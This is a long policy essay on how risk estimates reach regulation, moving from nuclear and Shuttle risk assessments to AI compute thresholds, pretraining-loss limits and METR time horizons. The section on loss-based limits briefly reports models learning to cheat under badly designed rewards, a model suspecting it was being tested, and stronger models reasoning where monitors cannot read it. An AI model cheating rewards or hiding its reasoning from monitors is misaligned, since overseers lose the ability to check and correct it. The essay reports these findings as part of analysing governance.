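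On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. This was a fairly ordinary disturbance, of the kind engineers call a transient. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

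Rasmussen's team had found that transients, small coolant leaks and human error all contributed substantially to the risk. The Three Mile Island accident combined all three. Six months earlier, the Lewis committee had complained that the NRC gave these findings too little weight in its research and rules.

The accident at Three Mile Island also counted against one of the committee's suspicions. Lewis and colleagues had thought it quite likely that the study underestimated how much operators would help in an emergency, as they had at Browns Ferry. They had also acknowledged that operators might make matters much worse, as they did at Three Mile Island.

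The accident gave much less support to the study's overall probability. One partly melted core after several hundred reactor-years is compatible with a wide range of risks, and the committee had already said that the study's range was too narrow. The study's mistakes about valves and groundwater also remained. The accident did support the study's list of things to worry about, which engineers could use without trusting the overall probability. They had already done so once, after Rasmussen's team found during the study that a fault involving check valves was the largest contributor to the risk of a meltdown in one type of reactor. By 1978 the industry had dealt with the fault in the plants concerned.

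Objections to the width of the ranges mattered a great deal to anyone who wanted to say that reactors were 10,000 times safer than other activities, but much less to an engineer deciding whether to study small leaks before large ones. The committee's doubts about fires and earthquakes were decision-relevant for that engineer, because the study had dismissed both as minor, and an engineer who trusted its ranking would have neglected them.

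### Agreeing on the method first

The NRC's commissioners did not issue a policy statement encouraging the use of risk assessment in all regulatory matters until August 1995. Even then, they limited its use to what the methods and data could support, and told staff to use it alongside the older approach of requiring safeguards against a fixed set of accidents.

NRC staff still had to decide whether to trust the assessment that a particular company submitted. The NRC issued its answer on a trial basis in February 2004 as *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (Regulatory Guide 1.200). The third revision, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), sets out the current arrangement.

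The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish a standard that lists what a risk assessment must contain. The NRC's staff review and endorse the standard, noting any exceptions. A company then builds a general model of its plant, called the base model, and a team of qualified reviewers checks it against the standard and records its strengths and weaknesses. When the company later uses the model to support a request to the NRC, such as permission to test certain equipment less often, the staff can concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns instead of reviewing the whole model again.

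Besides saving work, the agreement settles arguments about methods in advance. In 1975 a critic who disliked the answer could attack any step, and the NRC had no agreed rule for telling a serious objection from a trivial one. Under the guide, engineers decide whether a method of estimating pump failures is acceptable before they know how it will affect a particular plant's result. A company that wants a method that makes its plant look safer, or an opponent who wants a harsher one, has to get the standard changed for every plant. The IPCC also tries to settle objections before publication, but its governments negotiate the findings themselves rather than a standard method for reaching them.

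A second guide, Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets out how the staff should use the risk estimate. If a proposed change raises the chance of core damage by less than one in a million per year, they will consider it whatever the plant's total risk. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, they will normally consider the change only if the plant's total chance of core damage is below one in 10,000 per year. They will not normally consider a change with a larger increase. A low estimate is not enough on its own, because the change must also keep adequate safety margins and more than one layer of protection.

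The arrangement has drawbacks. The nuclear industry developed the peer-review process, and the Lewis committee had already noticed that most of the people competent to review a reactor study worked for the industry. A mistake in the standard can also end up in every plant's model. The 2020 revision sets out how reviewers should judge newly developed methods, which is meant to leave room for improvement, and the staff can still examine a model in depth when a request is unusual.

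Agreement on one technology also does not carry over to the next. The standard was written for light-water reactors, so the NRC needed a separate trial guide for other designs. It first issued that guide in March 2022, and the August 2026 revision, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), was still for trial use.

### NASA drops the method and takes it back

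NASA experimented with fault trees during the Apollo programme. Boyer (2018), a NASA risk analyst, says in a presentation that the agency thought the estimated risk was too high and abandoned the method. Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, reports that the analysis put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", and that NASA's administrator feared such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work.

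The story is second-hand, and NASA's own guide to risk assessment introduces it with "Legend has it". If the 5 per cent figure meant the chance that one landing mission would succeed, it was badly wrong for the missions that flew. Six of the seven attempts to land succeeded, and at 5 per cent each the chance of that is about one in ten million. Perhaps the analysts were far too pessimistic, or perhaps engineers fixed the worst dangers after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967. With the analysts' calculations, NASA could have found out which. Instead, Jones reports, the head of Apollo reliability and safety concluded that "Statistics don't count for anything."

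NASA therefore designed the Shuttle without formal risk assessment. According to Bell and Esch (1989) in *The Space Shuttle*, the agency relied on careful design instead, and both politics and its engineering culture influenced the choice. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

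The gap was just as wide for the main engines alone.

| Who estimated | Chance that the main engines cause a failure, per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so that is one surprise in 500 engine flights. Each Shuttle had three engines but could survive some engine failures, and other known faults remained unsolved. Feynman concluded that the chance of the engines causing a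 failure could not be below 1 in 500 per mission.

Anyone can dispute the steps in that calculation, but the managers gave no steps for their figure. NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. They also said that crewed programmes used engineering judgement instead of numerical probability, but this did not explain why their own engineers' judgement differed from theirs by a factor of a thousand.

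A bare number can evidently satisfy decision makers who already want to go ahead. Before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three, even though the seals were not meant to erode at all. NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and some at half, but officials treated its predictions as exact. The uncertainty they ignored was relevant to the decision because the erosion could easily have been worse on the next flight.

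After the accident, a National Academies review argued that confidence in engineering comes from measuring a risk and controlling it. NASA began trying probabilistic assessment, though Bell and Esch found that a shortage of statistical data held back the first attempts. By 2001 the method was gaining acceptance and was required for some launches (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001, *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*). NASA's procedural rules now call for quantitative and qualitative risk assessment, and the agency sets probabilistic safety limits for crewed missions to the International Space Station.

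In 2003 a second Shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth. The New York Times (2005) reported that NASA then put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, more than double its figure before the accident. The record was two losses in 113 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, the chance of at least two losses in that many flights would have been about 31 per cent. If it had been the managers' 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. The formal estimate before Columbia was therefore too low by a factor of about two, compared with a factor of more than a thousand for the managers' estimate.

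### What changed between neglect and use

| Estimate | Could outsiders follow the method? | Had users agreed on it beforehand? | Did a rule say what to do with the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's reported chance of success | No | No | No |
| Overall risk in WASH-1400 | With great difficulty | No | No |
| Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 | No | No | No |
| Reactor assessments under Guide 1.200 | Specialists could | Yes | Yes |
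| NASA's later assessments | Specialists could | Partly | For some missions |

Showing the method was not enough to make an estimate last. WASH-1400 showed far more of its method than the Shuttle's managers did of theirs, but its headline number lasted barely three years. Because the report included its working, though, the Lewis committee could separate the parts worth keeping from the rest. The Apollo analysis seems to have left nothing that engineers could repair.

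Agreeing on the method beforehand and having a rule for using the result probably did more than showing the method to make acting on risk estimates routine. Without these, a regulator who receives an estimate has to decide at the same time whether the method is sound and how much risk is too much, in front of people who already want a particular answer.

We can't prove from this history that these were the causes, because other things changed too. In both cases, the return to the method followed a disaster. Under the new arrangement, nuclear companies also had a reason to pay for models and reviews, since a good assessment could earn them relief from costly requirements. And by 1995 reactors had run for many more years, so analysts had records of real failures for many parts where Rasmussen's team had relied on expert opinion. People adapting the method to AI do not yet have such records.

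## Did published reasoning help put compute thresholds into law?

Nuclear regulators wrote probabilities into their guides after engineers had agreed how to calculate them. Lawmakers dealing with AI have instead adopted compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. American laws and bills mostly use 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union uses 10^25. Choosing a threshold is a judgment about risk, since models above it get more scrutiny than models below it. Yet nobody published an estimate of how likely a model above either threshold was to cause harm.

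### Why lawmakers chose computation

A developer can calculate the computation in a training run from the chips and the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, but the company gets only 40 per cent of that in practice. The run uses

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is over the European line and under the American one. The company knows most of this when it plans the run, so it can notify a regulator before the model exists. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until there is a model, and their results depend on how hard the testers try.

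More computation also tended to produce more capable models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed that language models got steadily and predictably better at predicting text as developers used more computation, more data and larger models. The results did not show at what point a model could help with, for example, a biological weapon. But for several years afterwards, the most capable models were usually those trained with the most computation.

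Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that computation correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They would use it only as a first filter to select models for notification and testing, and the test results should help decide which safeguards the developer needs. They call computation an imperfect proxy for risk and want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. They published this in May 2024, when both thresholds were already in place.

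### Two lines in six weeks

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests for any model above 10^26 FLOP. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order contained no explanation of either figure.

The closest thing to public reasoning was *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published that July by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. It offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple cut-off but did not show that danger began there. The figure was attractive in practice because no known model exceeded it. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25. The rule would therefore apply to the next generation and cost companies nothing for models they had already released.

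In December 2023, European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which includes a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", though the developer may argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. In questions and answers published that month, the Commission justified the number by saying that it captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well enough.

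That is a reason to look at certain models, not evidence that they were dangerous, but readers can check whether it still holds. The American figure had no stated purpose, so it is harder to tell when it has gone out of date.

These adoptions fit poorly with the view that officials act on a number only when they can see how it was made. Both governments wrote one into a rule within weeks of each other, with at most a sentence or two of justification. The duties these rules impose help explain why, since officials need less evidence to take a less burdensome precaution. A government that asks for a report loses little if it draws the line in the wrong place, whereas one that bans a model could lose a great deal.

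The American order was also easy to undo, and President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. A week earlier, Biden's administration had used 10^26 again in export rules known as the AI Diffusion Framework, which Trump's administration withdrew in May. By then, state lawmakers had taken up the same threshold.

### California's two attempts

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Early versions also covered any model that could be expected to match, on standard benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Amendments replaced that clause with a cost requirement, so the bill applied only if the training computation also cost more than $100 million. This gave smaller companies more certainty, but the removed clause was the only part of the definition that would have kept up with better training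 methods.

The bill went much further than Biden's order. It would have required developers to have a written safety plan, a way to shut a model down and, from 2026, outside audits. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the threshold, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people would use a model, and said he would not settle for a law that was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

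Newsom may have refused to act because he hadn't seen the method. But large technology companies and several Californian members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so asking for more analysis may have been a polite way to turn it down. What he did once he had the analysis is a better test of whether it influenced him.

He had asked a group of academics to produce it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the work, published a draft for comment in March 2025 and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. The report compared thresholds based on a developer's size, the cost of training, a model's measured abilities, and the model's effects in use. It treated computation as the most attractive of the cost measures but advised combining it with others. It called thresholds imperfect but necessary.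 It did not recommend a number, but urged lawmakers to make sure they could change the number or replace the measure.

Wiener then expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow much of the report's advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law's core requirement, as the think tank Brookings explains, is that each large developer publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no shutdown requirement.

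SB 53 kept the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that size is a poor guide to danger, applied equally to SB 53, but he signed it anyway. The analysis appears to have changed the duties in the law but not the threshold.

Negotiation also changed the bill, and not always as the experts had recommended. To meet opposition, legislators dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, although the report had favoured outside checks. They raised the revenue at which a developer counts as "large" from $100 million to $500 million a year. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The final law therefore depended more on the 10^26 compute threshold than the earlier draft had. From 2027 a state department must review the definitions each year,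 but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

The report probably made SB 53 easier to sign. Newsom had publicly asked for an analysis, and his office could now describe the law as a response to one. That is real use of the report, though part of it may be symbolic, since the lighter duties had already made the bill more acceptable. We can't separate the effect of the lighter duties from that of the published reasoning, because both changed together. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and the failure that July of an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws may also have helped.

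Other states followed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. New York's law also uses the 10^26 threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Lawmakers have converged on what developers should do, but they have debated that far more than which models the laws should cover.

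### Too many models, or too few

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Better data and more work after the main training run can make a small model outperform a larger one. Hooker also noted that no deployed model met the American threshold at the time, so the rule was based on a belief about future models rather than evidence about existing ones. She preferred thresholds that move as models change, combined with other measures of risk.

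Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They and Hooker disagree mainly about what a threshold is for. Some errors are tolerable if it decides which developers must send a notice and run tests, but Hooker's objections are decisive if it decides which models are safe. SB 53 falls somewhere between these two uses, because a model below the threshold is exempt from all of the law's duties, and nobody has to test whether it should be.

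Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examined a different weakness by estimating how many models a fixed threshold will catch as computing gets cheaper. They assumed that the total computation used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower, and they admit that the weighting is subjective. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent after that, then divided this among models of different sizes in the same pattern as developers had followed from 2017 to 2023.

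| Line | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

A threshold that rose with the largest training run would cover a steadier number of models, about 14 to 16 a year if it included every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The research group Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators using a fixed threshold would have to either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

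Kumar and Manning warn that their totals aren't the number of models any one law would cover. A Chinese model sold only in China, for example, would fall outside both laws. Still, theirs is one of the few published analyses of compute thresholds that a legislator could use directly, because it shows how much work each threshold would create for a regulator.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases much less. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a fuller account the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thought that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without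 a training run above 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish and Kaplan, who had helped show in 2020 why computation was a useful guide to capability, were now explaining why it had become a poor one.

The disclosure also weakens one of Heim and Koessler's arguments. McCandlish says that outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's training computation were generally too high. An inspector with access to the records could presumably check the figure, but researchers working from public information could not. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to outside estimates of this sort.

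Some of the strongest models may therefore fall outside SB 53's model-specific duties, while a weaker model trained inefficiently could be subject to them. A company with even one model above the compute threshold is still a "frontier developer" under the law. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the gap matters more for companies that would rather not publish any.

The forecast and the disclosure imply opposite corrections to the threshold. It should rise as computing gets cheaper if the aim is to keep the regulator's workload manageable, but fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to catch any model with dangerous abilities. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10^24, in 2026, below even the European threshold. A government that had published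 its reason for choosing 10^26 would at least know which correction to make.

### The bills before Congress

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer's obligations depend on its size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers must let an independent organisation assess their safety measures.

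The bill would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of these thresholds and require a review at least every two years. The official would have to publish each decision and the basis for it, which is more openness than the original figure received. But the official could only raise the thresholds, as a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, confirms. The criteria include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which, after Anthropic's disclosure, are the best reason to lower the compute threshold. An under secretary who reached that conclusion could publish it but could not lower the threshold.

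Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for the compute threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of Kaplan's article. In October, *Politico* obtained and reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the draft represented proposals the company had been advocating since June.

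David Sacks, the technology investor whom Trump had appointed as his AI adviser, objected the next day. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces his post, in which he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected the bill to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

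Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 has about twice as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26. Even so, it puts only 165 models worldwide above 10^25, several of them from the same companies, which is far from most of Silicon Valley. Their count does leave out companies that modify somebody else's model, and it stops in 2028, while Sacks was talking about what would happen eventually. A better answer to his objection is that a revenue or spending floor, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would protect small companies from the heavier duties wherever lawmakers set the compute line. The objection is therefore a weak reason to keep the line at 10^26, though it is a good reason to add a floor.

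When Sacks wrote, Anthropic had not yet disclosed how little computation its 2026 models had used. For about six months, its request for a lower threshold therefore lacked the strongest evidence in its favour. The company had commercial reasons to keep its training figures private, as any developer would, but critics argued about the threshold without knowing that the higher one might miss the models it was meant to cover.

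| Law or proposal | Compute line | Other tests | Public reason for the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | 10^26 | None | None in the order |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10^25 | Commission can add smaller models | Caught the leading models of the time |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Same figure as the US order |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Expert report discussed thresholds but gave no number |
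| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending | None in the bill; later reviews must give one |
| Anthropic's request, from June 2026 | 10^25 | For large developers | Training figures disclosed in December 2026 |

Two newer federal bills rely more on regulators' judgement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act by the powers each would create. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, and independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even inside the company.

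The sponsors announced the SAFE AI outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which uses the term "frontier models" but gives no compute figure. In it, Jacobs says the proposal "is built to adapt as the technology changes". When a regulator tests models directly, the threshold for coverage matters less because it only determines which models get tested. But companies still need to know in advance whether they are covered, which was the original reason for counting computation.

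### A possible replacement with its data attached

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a lot of evidence about another measure, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. If *p* were always one half, the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which would be 2 in this case.

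Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that companies use perplexity as a common yardstick. He published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5, acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. He expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

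OpenAI was already close to that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model in November was at 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in two or three months and 0.68 in about four, though this is a rough calculation from a short trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

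A threshold based on loss would correct the main fault of a compute threshold, because a better algorithm that produces a better predictor lowers the loss however little computation it uses. But companies' loss figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI measured its models on its own code. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, but that does not mean Claude is three times better.

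Part of the difference comes from how each company splits text into tokens (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company cuts the passage into 150 tokens, its loss per token is 0.8. If the other cuts it into 200, its loss per token is 0.6. Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so it would seem closer to a shared limit than it was.

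Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own curve, and four days later Kaplan did. Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's article, agreed that companies need shared measures, and described loss as an excellent research tool. But he gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss.

His most persuasive objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. 机器之心 reproduces the comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

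| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have led a regulator to hold back GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Pachocki partly anticipated this objection by proposing limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", but he made perplexity the main one.

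Kaplan next objects that a developer could game the loss, making it look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing the last steps of pretraining or adding a second training goal. Customers never see the loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. To look weak on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies to train smaller models much harder with reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits, its larger models misbehaved less. The misalignment scores (lower is better) were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary, and the evidence is weak because it covers only four models from one company,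 and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. Kaplan also concedes that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning where monitors can't read it, which is one reason OpenAI wants a limit on pretraining.

Anthropic has an interest here, because a crude limit on loss per token would bind it before OpenAI. But the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 uses OpenAI's own loss figures, so it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic about loss. A rival took twelve days to show, using Pachocki's data, which models his measure would misplace, but more than three years passed between the American order and the disclosure that some of the strongest models were below its threshold. Publishing the data brought objections sooner and made them specific enough to act on.

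Kaplan would instead keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with access like an employee's would check unreleased models. None of the three federal bills would need to settle this argument in its text. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to set and keep limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. The centre could base those limits on loss, computation or a capability index. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and OpenAI would pass Pachocki's range well before then if its recent trend continued.

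## How have governments used forecasts of AI capability?

Officials need some idea of what AI will be able to do in a few years, because a law drafted now may take effect after the technology has changed. Three capability forecasts have reached governments since early 2025, and they differ greatly in how much of their method they show. METR publishes the code and data behind a measure called the time horizon. The scenario *AI 2027* includes a statistical model alongside its story. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, summarises other people's research and gives no probabilities of its own for future capability.

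### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if the trend continued and carried over to real work, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month.

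METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used from January 2026 had 228 tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. Staff check these runs for cheating, but the time the model takes does not count.

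METR next fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50 per cent the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α ÷ β. With invented values of 3.2 for α and 0.4 for β, the 50 per cent horizon is 2⁸, or 256 minutes. At 80 per cent the left side is about 1.39, and the horizon drops to about 23 minutes. The same test results can therefore be reported as a horizon of over four hours or under half an hour, depending on the success rate chosen.

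Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and calculates their doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that the doubling time depends on where the trend starts. The last column below is a simple extrapolation from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours when it came out in late November 2025. It gives the date when the horizon would reach 160 hours, roughly a month of work, after five more doublings.

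| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

A legislator reading the chart in early 2026 could have expected to have either one year or two and a half years to prepare, depending on which trend they used. The faster trends fit recent models better, but there are fewer recent models to judge by.

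### How much the noise matters

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than they look on the smooth chart. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about sixteen months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's test set had few very long tasks, so a handful of results could swing the estimate. METR had often guessed how long those tasks take people, and had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 was also close to the limit of what the test could measure, since it sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in that range. In May METR added a notice to the chart saying that measurements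 above 16 hours were unreliable.

A noisy estimate can still show that an earlier forecast was too low. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but raised a forecast because of it. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, Cotra's guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

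METR's openness let outsiders check its analysis. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted its data with a more flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper did not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

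In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human task times, which METR treats as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the intervals around the models' time horizons by 14 per cent, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

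A factor of 2.3 is only about 1.2 doublings, so it would move the month-long horizon about five months earlier or later. That is unlikely to change whether a government prepares, but a slower doubling time could. One possible source of error in the doubling time remains untested. If METR happened to recruit stronger professionals for its harder tasks, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take most people. The underestimate would grow with task difficulty, which would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

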